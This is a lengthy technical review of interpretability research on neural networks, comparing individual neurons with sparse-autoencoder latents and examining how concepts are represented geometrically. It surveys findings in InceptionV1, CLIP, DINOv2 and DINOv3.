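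Combinations matter more if a model uses many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted under a pseudonym, measured the smallest share of neurons that each of 23 language models could keep on each token without the loss rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. In all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about twenty times as high.

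| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Counting all the neurons also makes the original sparsity figure look less impressive. Tigges and colleagues had left out a group of neurons that is active on every token. With that group included, inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the companion paper. A better way of choosing the neurons lowers this to 12%.

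These counts show that readable neurons would not make a large model's behaviour easy to explain. Someone with a perfect description of every neuron would still have to consider 286,000 of them for one token of the largest Gemma. This may partly explain why Cammarata and critics such as Hilton disagree, since a person can understand nearly all of a system's parts without understanding much of what it does. The counts don't test whether people can understand an individual neuron, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim. They also all come from language models, so the numbers for image models could be quite different.

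### Why the residual stream may be different

Clean neurons would not necessarily make autoencoders redundant, because many autoencoders for image models, including *Prisma*'s, work on the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that well-trained transformers without spare capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons.

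The stream is under more pressure because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. The "Base" vision transformer has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total, and they all write to a stream with 768 dimensions. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream, multiplied by its activation. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so most of the neurons' directions must overlap with others, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

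Overlap also does more harm inside the MLP. In the stream, a later layer can filter out a little interference between features, much as the ReLU removed small false readings in the example with dogs, cars and violins. If the neurons that do the computing also mix features, they add errors of their own, which pass to later layers. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the effort. She also points to a method for splitting a network's weights into separate components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

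*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives her view some indirect support. A toy network with 50 neurons had seemed to compute 100 functions, which would have been a clear case of individual neurons contributing to several functions at once. The paper traces the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training task. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

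Others think that the neurons and the residual stream both mix features together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that MLP neurons are polysemantic and contribute to different features in different contexts. They argue that even a perfect list of features would not make the weights readable, because the features still have to interact through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected just because their directions overlap. Anthropic therefore published work on both sides of the debate about neurons within about three months. Linsefors agrees with Turner and colleagues that the residual stream is crowded.

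Much of the evidence on each side may therefore be compatible. An autoencoder can be useful for the residual stream of CLIP or DINOv2 even if the same model's MLP neurons can be understood without one. Cammarata's result for InceptionV1, a convolutional network, is weak evidence about the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, because those coordinates could be rotated without changing what the model does.

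If the neurons are readable, however, they also offer another way to read the stream. Their 36,864 output directions form a dictionary that needs no training, with an expansion factor of 48, not far from the 64 in some of *Prisma*'s autoencoders. Such a dictionary would require a neuron's output to keep roughly the same meaning across layers, and Shone and Dunlap found that it does across most layers of a language model. The dictionary would be incomplete, because attention, which moves information between tokens, also writes to the stream. Researchers would learn more about image models by comparing these directions with an autoencoder's latents, on the same layer of the same vision transformer, than by collecting more percentages from language models.

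### Training a model to be sparse from the start

Another option is to train the model so that its own coordinates are readable. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP's final embedding, which ordinarily has the same problem as the residual stream. CLIP compares a picture with a caption by the similarity of their embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged, so ordinary training does not push individual coordinates to be meaningful.

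Qin and colleagues added a ReLU after CLIP's last step, so that no coordinate can be negative, and expanded the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296. CLIP learns to separate mismatched pictures and captions, and the ReLU changes how it can do this. Without the ReLU, the embeddings (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) have a similarity of zero although both use both coordinates. With it, the similarity is zero only if the two embeddings share no active coordinates. Training therefore pushes unrelated pictures and captions to use different coordinates, and most coordinates become zero for any given picture. In small trials, this worked better than an L1 penalty or TopK, which forced the embedding to be sparse from the beginning and hurt what the model could learn.

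They then trained a larger model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs and compared it with an ordinary CLIP model of the same type. About 0.66% of the larger model's coordinates, or roughly 365, are active at once. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Six general classification tests, average | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet (one of the six) | 78.0 | 77.1 |
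| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs (one of the six) | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Six tests with finer categories, average | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Finding the picture for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Finding the caption for a picture | 62.7 | 59.9 |

Sparsity did little harm to accuracy, and the sparse model did better on some tests. Its average gain of half a point on the general tests came entirely from ImageNet-A, and on the other five it was about 0.2 points worse on average. It was also consistently worse at matching pictures with captions, perhaps because it concentrates on the main subject while captions often mention several things. The larger embedding increases the image encoder's size by 14%, and Qin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

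They also report that the sparse model is easier to interpret than existing autoencoders. Their measure, called clarity, is the average similarity between the pictures that activate a coordinate, as judged by OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet, an even sparser version of their model scored 0.559, a *Prisma* autoencoder scored 0.519, and the baseline for the data set was 0.485. The comparison is uneven because the *Prisma* autoencoder was built for a smaller CLIP model and used 916 latents per picture, against 344 for the sparse model. Daujotas's autoencoder, which scored 0.521, used more than 10,000. An autoencoder as sparse as their model, on a CLIP of the same size, might have scored as well. Clarity also favours coordinates whose pictures resemble one another overall. Cammarata's V-shape neuron, whose pictures include foxes, flames and fireboats, would probably score badly even if his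 reading of it is right.

Because each coordinate keeps its place throughout training, Qin and colleagues could also track how its meaning changed. One coordinate first responded to red fruits and assorted animals, then mainly to rose hips, and finally to both rose hips and the dog rose, the plant that bears them. The later steps resemble recursive generalization, but the coordinate began with a mixture and became narrower. Another coordinate went from goatee beards to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to the footballer David Beckham. Each new meaning has a visible connection to the previous one, but replaced it instead of branching off from it. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes reflect what the model learns or noise in its training.

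## The case that concepts are more than single directions

A neuron and a latent are both single directions in activation space, and the activation's strength along a direction measures how much of something is present. This suits a concept like "violin", which can be absent, faint or obvious, but it suits the orientation of an edge less well. Orientation is a value in a continuous range rather than an amount, and the range returns to its start after 180 degrees. Some researchers therefore think the unit to look for is often a shape in activation space.

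The shape of a concept's representation depends on the concept. A continuous range such as orientation or colour would form a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. A hierarchy such as animal, dog and greyhound would have specific directions branching off general ones. Other concepts might be regions bounded by extreme examples, so that "rabbit" is the area around one corner.

### A circle of orientations

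Suppose a layer represents the orientation of an edge in two dimensions. An edge looks the same after turning 180 degrees, so an edge at angle θ gets the activation (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). As the edge turns through 180 degrees, the activation goes once around a circle. Horizontal edges are at (1, 0) and vertical edges are on the opposite side, at (−1, 0).

Two dictionaries can describe this circle. One has four broad latents, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The other has 18 narrow latents, one for every 10 degrees, and keeps only the largest reading.

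| Dictionary | Active per edge | Explained variance | Average L1 penalty | Range of one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 broad latents | 2 | 100% | 1.27 | 45° either side |
| 18 narrow latents | 1 | 99% | 1.00 | 5° either side |

The broad latents reconstruct every edge exactly. For example, an edge at 10 degrees activates the 0-degree latent at 0.94 and the 45-degree latent at 0.34. The narrow latents make small errors on edges that fall between them, but they halve the number of active latents and lower the sparsity penalty. If the dictionary has room for enough latents, the penalty therefore favours dividing the circle into many pieces, which researchers call tiling.

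Suppose a sparse autoencoder splits edge orientation into 18 latents, one for edges near 0 degrees, another for edges near 10 degrees, and so on. A researcher browsing the top images would find each latent easy to describe. But the descriptions would not show that the latents belong together, that 170 degrees is next to 0, or that the model needs only two dimensions for all of them, so the researcher would count 18 concepts where the model has one quantity. The researcher might also wrongly conclude that orientation hardly matters to the model, because switching off the 10-degree latent affects only a small share of edges.

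Tiling is sometimes justified, however. InceptionV1's curve detectors are individual neurons that divide up orientations in much the same way, as do cells in the brain's visual cortex. The 18 narrow latents are a fair description of the model if its later layers respond to separate slices of orientation, but they obscure what the model does if those layers use the two coordinates directly.

### Do autoencoders find the whole shape?

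In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape needs, rebuilds every point of the shape. In "shattering", the latents divide the shape into nearly separate pieces, as the 18 narrow ones do. In "dilution", many overlapping latents contribute to rebuilding the shape, and no small group is enough. The four broad latents come close to capture. Two would not be enough without the bias, because strengths cannot be negative.

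They first tested autoencoders on artificial data made by adding together a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes when they kept about four latents per input. Keeping fewer broke the shapes up, and keeping more diluted them. The choice of L0 can thus determine whether a shape is visible in the dictionary.

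Bhalla and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Its activations for days, colours, temperatures and years formed smooth curves and surfaces when plotted. Moving an activation gradually from the typical point for Wednesday to the one for Thursday also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the shapes affect what the model does. The researchers then trained autoencoders of five designs, with average L0 values from 64 to 256. For each shape, they picked the most helpful latents one at a time and measured how well the group rebuilt the shape. On average, the improvement levelled off only after far more latents than the shape has dimensions, which is dilution. Among the latents for years, some tracked the last digit and became active once a decade, while others tracked the decade.

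To put the pieces back together, they looked at which latents are active together and which avoid each other. They recorded each latent as *s* = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The *h* terms account for how often each latent is active, and each *J* describes the direct link between two latents. A positive *J* means that the two tend to be active together, while a strongly negative *J* means that they tend to be active on different inputs, as the 10-degree and 20-degree latents would be. A group with strong links of either sign may therefore represent one shape. The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for the uncertainty of a scientific measurement.

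This is promising, but the comparison of ways to group latents used only nine latents from three known concepts. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things obscure the links between latents. They also suggest that curved shapes explain why dictionaries differ between training runs and why changing a single latent often works badly. That could be right, but the explanation was proposed after these failures were known. It would be more convincing if latents that belong to a curve varied more between runs than latents for things like violins.

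### Each design assumes a geometry

The type of autoencoder also affects which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues this from the region of activation space where a latent is active.

A ReLU latent is active whenever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if a flat cut separates that concept from everything else, and the same is true of JumpReLU. A TopK latent is active when its reading is among the largest, so its region depends on the other latents and looks more like a cone. This suits concepts that differ in direction. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

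Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In one test, the clusters lay in a plane, and no straight line could separate those nearest the centre from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's examples it catches, and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension.

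They then built a design for both problems, called SpaDE. Each latent has a location in activation space, and its reading depends on how close the activation is to that location:

*z* = sparsemax(−λ‖*x* − *w*ᵢ‖²)

Here *w*ᵢ is the location of latent *i*. Sparsemax adds the same amount to every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the strengths add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, it adds 0.7 and gives strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A latent's region can now be a small enclosed area, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane.

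On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best latents also matched the classes better than those of the other designs, and scored perfectly on a few, such as French horns. This test is less convincing, partly because the dictionaries had only 200 latents for 768 dimensions, whereas autoencoders normally have many times more latents than dimensions. All four designs also kept the ten classes apart when Hindupur and colleagues compared the full lists of latent strengths. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it may split them too finely. The experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas most concepts in a photograph can appear together.

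The general argument doesn't depend on SpaDE being the best design. It does raise a problem for discovery without labels, because researchers need to know the shape of the concepts to choose the right autoencoder, and that shape is part of what they want to find out. They could train several designs on the same activations and see where the results differ, but this would not reveal a shape that all the designs miss.

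### Regions instead of directions in DINOv2

The most detailed evidence for image models comes from Fel and colleagues' study of DINOv2. They started from the linear representation hypothesis. As Chiaburu and colleagues describe it, this hypothesis requires a dictionary's directions to be nearly perpendicular and few of them to be active at once. The 32,000 latents that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 depart from both conditions.

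Three latents were active across the entire data set and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the picture. Many directions overlapped more than random ones would. For instance, the latents most useful for outlining objects formed a tight cluster, and the top 50 all followed borders. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, including one for vertical and horizontal lines. Either the circle of orientations or a straight line with a concept at each end would produce such a pair.

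Some of this overlap may come from the dictionary rather than from DINOv2. Fel and colleagues note that minimising reconstruction error may put more latents where activations vary most. Their archetypal design, which builds every direction from real activations, may also have brought the directions closer together. The researchers therefore also examined the patch tokens without a dictionary. Within a single image, the tokens varied smoothly and in few dimensions, even with positional information removed.

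Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of mixtures, one from each of several groups. A token on a rabbit's back might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. The points being mixed are called archetypes. Within each group the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture always stays inside a region with archetypes at its corners. A concept is then an archetype or the area around it, and moving past the archetype leaves the region. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the mathematical name for adding regions together. It resembles a theory by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in which anything between two members of a category also belongs to that category.

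Transformers already compute something like this. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The layer then sums these outputs. But the vectors are computed from the current image, so the mathematics does not establish a fixed set of archetypes such as "rabbit" and "brown". MLP neurons also write to the residual stream, but not by averaging.

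Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Mixtures of ten archetypes per picture rebuilt the tokens at least as well as the autoencoder did. This comparison seems uneven, because the archetypes were fitted to each picture, whereas the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all of them. DINOv2's training compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes, which may encourage such mixtures, so other encoders may not share the pattern.

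Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer are not enough to determine which regions were summed. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from three concepts with two extremes each or from two concepts with three extremes each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to distinguish between such possibilities.

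### Keeping general concepts in the dictionary

Hierarchies cause a different problem. Suppose that ten kinds of animal are equally common and that a model represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog", a cat as "animal" plus "cat", and so on, with perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with one latent for each of the ten sums can represent every picture with one active latent. With a separate "animal" latent, each picture would need two. Sparsity thus favours a dictionary with no latent for "animal", just as it favoured "red circle" over "red" and "circle".

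Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by training several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first *m* latents to rebuild the activation on their own, for several values of *m*:

*L* = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

Here *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents, and the formula omits a further term for dead latents. If the smallest dictionary has one latent, an "animal" latent leaves an error of 1 on every picture. An "animal plus dog" latent leaves no error on dogs but 1.5 on each of the other nine kinds, so its average error is 1.35. Training therefore puts something close to "animal" first, and later latents can add the kinds of animal.

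On two language models, Matryoshka training reduced absorption, in which specific latents take over cases from a general one, but made reconstruction slightly worse. The method treats a latent as general if it helps reconstruct many activations, so in photographs, blurred backgrounds might be placed ahead of a rarer general concept such as "musical instrument". The researcher also chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, or how to sample them. Each latent is still a single direction, and Matryoshka was one of the five designs in the experiments where Bhalla and colleagues found dilution.

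*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a version that nests sets of readings. It rebuilds each CLIP embedding several times from its strongest readings, doubling the number kept each time, and adds up the errors, so there is no need to settle on one value of *k*, the number of readings kept. This puts the coarsest information into the strongest readings for each picture, but doesn't reserve any latents for general concepts. The result is also not very sparse unless the user limits the number of active latents afterwards. The sparser of two versions left about 83% of latents at zero, but it has eight latents per embedding dimension, so the remaining 17% still outnumber the dimensions.

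### Choosing latents one after another

Matching-pursuit autoencoders change the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes all its readings at once, while a matching-pursuit encoder selects the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. In the earlier example of the three arrows, the activation had a dog at strength 2 and a car at strength 1, but the ordinary encoder gave the dog 1.5 and missed the car. The squared length of that activation is 3, and matching pursuit reduces it as follows.

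| Step | Latent selected | Strength added | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | car | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | dog | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 4 | car | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Further steps bring the totals ever closer to the correct 2 and 1. Subtracting the dog uncovers the car.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) developed this design for hierarchies of concepts in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. After each step, the part of the input not yet explained is perpendicular to the latent just selected. This suits a model in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. They tested it on an artificial tree of 20 concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed specific concepts with their general ones. Matryoshka kept the levels separate but pushed related concepts apart. Matching pursuit recovered both relationships, unless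 concepts at the same level overlapped heavily.

On CLIP, DINOv2 and two other image encoders, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs did with the same number of active latents. Each extra step reduced the error or left it unchanged, so users can wait until after training to choose how many latents to use. But the method keeps every latent it selects, so a poor first choice affects all the later ones. Costa and colleagues expect it to do worse where concepts do not form a hierarchy.

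Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder might find features the model cannot use. That worry applies here too, because a weighted sum along the car direction gives zero in this example. Costa and colleagues reply that a feature can be useful even if it can't be read with one weighted sum. On CLIP, ordinary autoencoders learned mostly separate latents for pictures and captions, whereas matching pursuit found many that responded to both. These shared latents fit CLIP's purpose of matching pictures with text, but finding them doesn't show whether CLIP uses them.

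### Parts, wholes and the reach of a latent

Image concepts also differ in how much of the picture they depend on. A latent labelled "dog" may respond to a whole dog or just to a patch of fur, and the images that activate it most strongly may not show which.

*Beyond Semantics*, published in April 2026, measures this for CLIP. For each latent, Ro, Choi and Kim took the five images that activated it most strongly and cropped each one twice, shifting the second crop by one patch. The pixels are identical where the crops overlap. Within that area, they calculated how far the latent's activity in one crop would have to move to match its activity in the other, as a share of the area's diagonal. With 13 × 13 shared patches, the diagonal is 18.4 patches long, so activity that moves six patches gives a score of 0.33. If a latent responds only to fur, its activity should stay on the fur and its score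 should be close to zero.

In three versions of CLIP, most latents had low scores, but distinct groups had high scores. When the researchers removed the low-scoring latents, CLIP mainly lost fine spatial detail. The high-scoring latents carried information about the whole scene, so a map of where one is active may reveal little about what it responds to. In DINOv2, for example, Fel and colleagues found latents that are active everywhere except on the main object, and that stop being active when the object is gone. The high scores in CLIP may partly reflect sensitivity to position, because shifting the crop changes each patch's position in the grid as well as its surroundings.

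Local-global autoencoders connect the two kinds of information. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) introduced them in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, noting that Matryoshka and matching-pursuit designs still work mostly at one scale. They train one dictionary on patch tokens and another on the activation for the whole image, then learn a table of links, *C*, between them:

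*z*_global ≈ ReLU(*C* *z̄*_local + *b*)

Here *z̄*_local combines each local latent's strengths across all patches. The links cannot be negative and most are zero, so each global concept depends on a few local ones. After learning the links, training alternates between fitting the local dictionary to the links and updating the links.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links on pictures where people had labeled parts, such as a bird's wing or tail. They used these labels to pick the latent that best matched each part and each of 11 categories, then checked which pairs the table connected.

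| Method (BatchTopK dictionaries) | Links that were correct | Correct links found |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often latents are active together | 83% | 63% |
| Local-global autoencoder | 90% | 89% |

The scores imply about 40 correct links in total, of which the new method found roughly 36 and counting found 25. The new method's advantage was much smaller with TopK dictionaries. The test is small, and it compares the table with human knowledge of animals and objects, not with CLIP's computation. A local latent can help predict a global one because the two appear in the same pictures, as grass and cows do. The local dictionary also changes to fit the links, so the links partly shape the concepts they connect.

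The design also discards some of the structure it was built to find. Combining strengths across all patches removes the patches' positions, so the table can link wheels to cars but cannot record that the wheels belong at the bottom. Because links cannot be negative, the table also cannot represent a part whose presence counts against a concept.

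## What the method has found in image models

Researchers had already studied the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers one at a time, so the model is a good test of whether sparse autoencoders can find features that those studies missed. Even the curve detectors, the best understood of these neurons, turned out to be an incomplete set.

### The missing curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in the layer mixed3b that are together supposed to cover all orientations. To check this, Cammarata and his colleagues drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and radius, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The researchers then plotted the responses around a circle, with the angle showing a curve's orientation and the distance from the centre showing the response.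 Ten evenly spaced detectors would have formed a complete ring, but the plot had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which cover some of the missing orientations.

Four years later, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of the model, using ImageNet pictures. The dictionaries had twice as many latents as neurons in the first layer and eight times as many in the branch of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors. She tested the latents with the same kind of drawings. Some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. Because the angle of each drawing is known exactly, the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of photographs.

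What the new latents represent is less certain, because autoencoders tend to divide a continuous range such as orientation into pieces. A curve at an orientation that no single neuron detects well may still weakly activate several neurons, and the autoencoder can give that combination its own latent. The new latents therefore show that the layer's activations distinguish these orientations, which nobody could see from single neurons, but not that later layers use each one as a separate feature.

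Gorton also split up some neurons that were hard to interpret. Earlier researchers could not categorise neuron 44 in layer conv2d1. The autoencoder divided it into latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast and for certain line patterns. In mixed3b, it divided a neuron that detects boundaries with fur on one side into a latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. The second case is less impressive, because that neuron could already be described fairly clearly as detecting boundaries, preferably with fur. Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1's neurons never needed splitting up.

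Gorton examined images at ten levels of activation, because a latent can seem to represent a single concept when only the images that activate it most strongly are examined. She believes her examples represent a general trend but did not test this systematically.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covers the next five layers. Bozoukov used TopK autoencoders with 16 times as many latents as neurons and 32 latents active at once, and trained each on about a billion activations from ImageNet. Some latents responded to animals facing left or right, and others to animals on one side of the picture. In later layers, some responded to particular breeds of dog. The animal latents drew mostly on the branches with large filters. Colour latents drew mostly on a branch whose filters cover a single position, which makes sense because recognising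 a colour requires little context. Researchers studying individual neurons had already noticed that InceptionV1's branches specialise, so Bozoukov extended a known pattern to more layers. His evidence also consists of selected examples.

### Countries, eras and pairs in CLIP

In 2024, early autoencoders for CLIP found concepts that involve more knowledge of the world. One with 65,536 latents worked on the CLS token in a late layer of a large CLIP model, using ImageNet pictures. Some of its latents appeared to match France, Turkey, the First World War, the 1950s, *Doctor Who*, taxidermy and animals eating other animals. The top pictures for an "Italy" latent included a dog photograph with a watermark ending in ".it", so the latent may respond partly to written text. Several of the other top pictures showed ambulances. This may only reflect what ImageNet contains, but the top pictures alone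 cannot rule out that the latent also responds to ambulances.

The dictionary was less varied than its size suggests, because the vast majority of its latents pointed in nearly the same direction and were active on seemingly unrelated pictures. In a smaller version with 16,384 latents, a picture activated about 26 latents on average, but one picture activated 6,458.

The same project compared the latents with the MLP neurons in that layer. The top pictures for each neuron typically mixed three or four unrelated things and were much harder to interpret than those for the latents. Excluding the near-random latents, about half pointed in a direction more similar to some neuron's output than chance would explain. But the threshold was a cosine similarity of only 0.14 (1 means the same direction), so even a latent that passed could be very different from any single neuron. These results suggest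 that the autoencoder did more than copy neurons, although nobody rated the two sets of pictures blind.

Daujotas trained a larger dictionary, with 163,840 latents, on the final embedding of a bigger CLIP model. The training set had 1.4 million pictures, fewer than nine per latent, and only 35% of the latents were ever active. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* suggests that the autoencoder needed more training. Many of the most active latents responded to low-level details such as slight differences in light. Others represented emotions, times of day, political activity or an object being held.

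The latent for "two of something" had a counterpart for three. A labelled test could easily miss both, because image labels usually name what is in a picture but not how many there are. The CLS-token autoencoder had a similar latent for repeated, identical animals or people. The two autoencoders were trained on different activations from different CLIP models, so these similar latents are less likely to be an accident of training, though both autoencoders used ImageNet.

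But researchers had already found much of this by studying individual neurons. In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and others described neurons for regions of the world, fictional universes and duplicates of the same thing in an earlier, convolutional version of CLIP. A commenter on Daujotas's post relays Goh's view that CLIP's neurons are surprisingly sparse, which could make them a stronger alternative to latents than the neurons of language models are. The mixed neurons in the CLS-token study are evidence against this, but they came from a vision transformer. Researchers would need to compare latents and neurons in the same model to tell whether autoencoders found anything that neurons could not have revealed.

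### What CLIP has that DINOv2 seems to lack

An autoencoder can also show how two models differ. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compared CLIP, which learned from captions, with DINOv2, which did not. For each model, they trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on 100 million ImageNet patch tokens from the 11th of 12 layers.

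One CLIP latent responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A latent for Germany responded to the Brandenburg Gate but not to the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German one. A latent for the United States responded to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV. A fourth latent responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes.

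The researchers then looked for counterparts in DINOv2. They selected patches in pictures of Brazil, added up each DINOv2 latent's strength over those patches, and examined the latents with the highest totals. One responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps. The closest match for "accident" did not respond to all the crashes, and its top pictures showed something else. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training on captions gives CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that DINOv2 does not learn from pictures alone.

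The evidence from CLIP in this comparison is fairly convincing, because pictures that look similar but differ in meaning did not activate the latents. The evidence from DINOv2 is weaker, because DINOv2 might represent Brazil through a combination of latents, or in a part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The researchers also chose the training settings by looking at the resulting latents, so different settings might have produced a better match.

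A probe would test more directly whether DINOv2 represents Brazil. If a probe trained on DINOv2's activations could recognise new pictures of Brazil, the activations would contain that information even without a matching latent. The autoencoder would still have been useful, because few people would have thought to test for Brazil without it. If DINOv2 does lack the concept, the lack of captions in its training may not be the only reason, because the two models also learned from different pictures.

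### Testing latents against hidden labels

All the findings so far depend on someone looking at latents and picking out interesting ones. In November 2025, Stevens and three co-authors published a more systematic test, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked how many concepts on an existing list an autoencoder would find without being given the list.

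The list came from ADE20K, a collection of pictures in which people had marked 150 kinds of object, such as beds, cars and sky. The model, a version of DINOv3 with 303 million parameters, divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch by 1,024 numbers in its final layer. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 100 million of these patch representations from ImageNet pictures. Some were ordinary ReLU autoencoders and others were Matryoshka autoencoders.

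They used the ADE20K labels only at this point. For each latent and each class of object, they fitted a tiny probe whose only input was that latent's strength. The 16,384 latents and 151 classes, including one for everything unlabelled, gave about 2.5 million probes. For each class, they kept the latent whose probe had the lowest loss on ADE20K's training pictures, then tested it on other pictures.

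The main score was average precision. For cars, this means ranking all patches by the probe's output and working down the list, checking what share of the patches so far show cars. A perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers counted a class as covered if its best latent scored at least 0.3. They also measured purity, the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.

Researchers compared sparse autoencoders with two older label-free methods. K-means clustering groups image patches with similar activations, and principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

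| Method | Active per patch | Explained variance | Average precision | Purity | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 16,384 clusters | 1 | 38% | 0.03 | 80% | 3% |
| Principal components | 256 | 65% | 0.09 | 61% | 8% |
| ReLU autoencoder | 64 | 54% | 0.31 | 75% | 42% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 6.5 | 30% | 0.32 | 81% | 45% |

The autoencoders matched far more of the human categories. For example, the cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads, while both autoencoders had a latent that covered people's whole bodies. The Matryoshka autoencoder matched the categories best, although it explained only 30% of the layer's variance, less than any other method. This is further evidence that better reconstruction does not always produce more recognisable concepts.

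The comparison puts clustering at a disadvantage. Each patch belongs to exactly one of 16,384 clusters, so a common object is likely to be spread across many of them. A cluster made up entirely of car patches, but containing only 2% of all car patches, would have an average precision of little more than 0.02. That would explain why clustering had almost the highest purity but almost no coverage. It might have done much better with a few hundred clusters. Principal component analysis was also at a disadvantage, because a space with 1,024 dimensions allows at most 1,024 components, while the autoencoders had 16,384 latents to match against each concept. The researchers did not test DINOv3's own neurons, which would have been the most informative comparison for the dispute about units.

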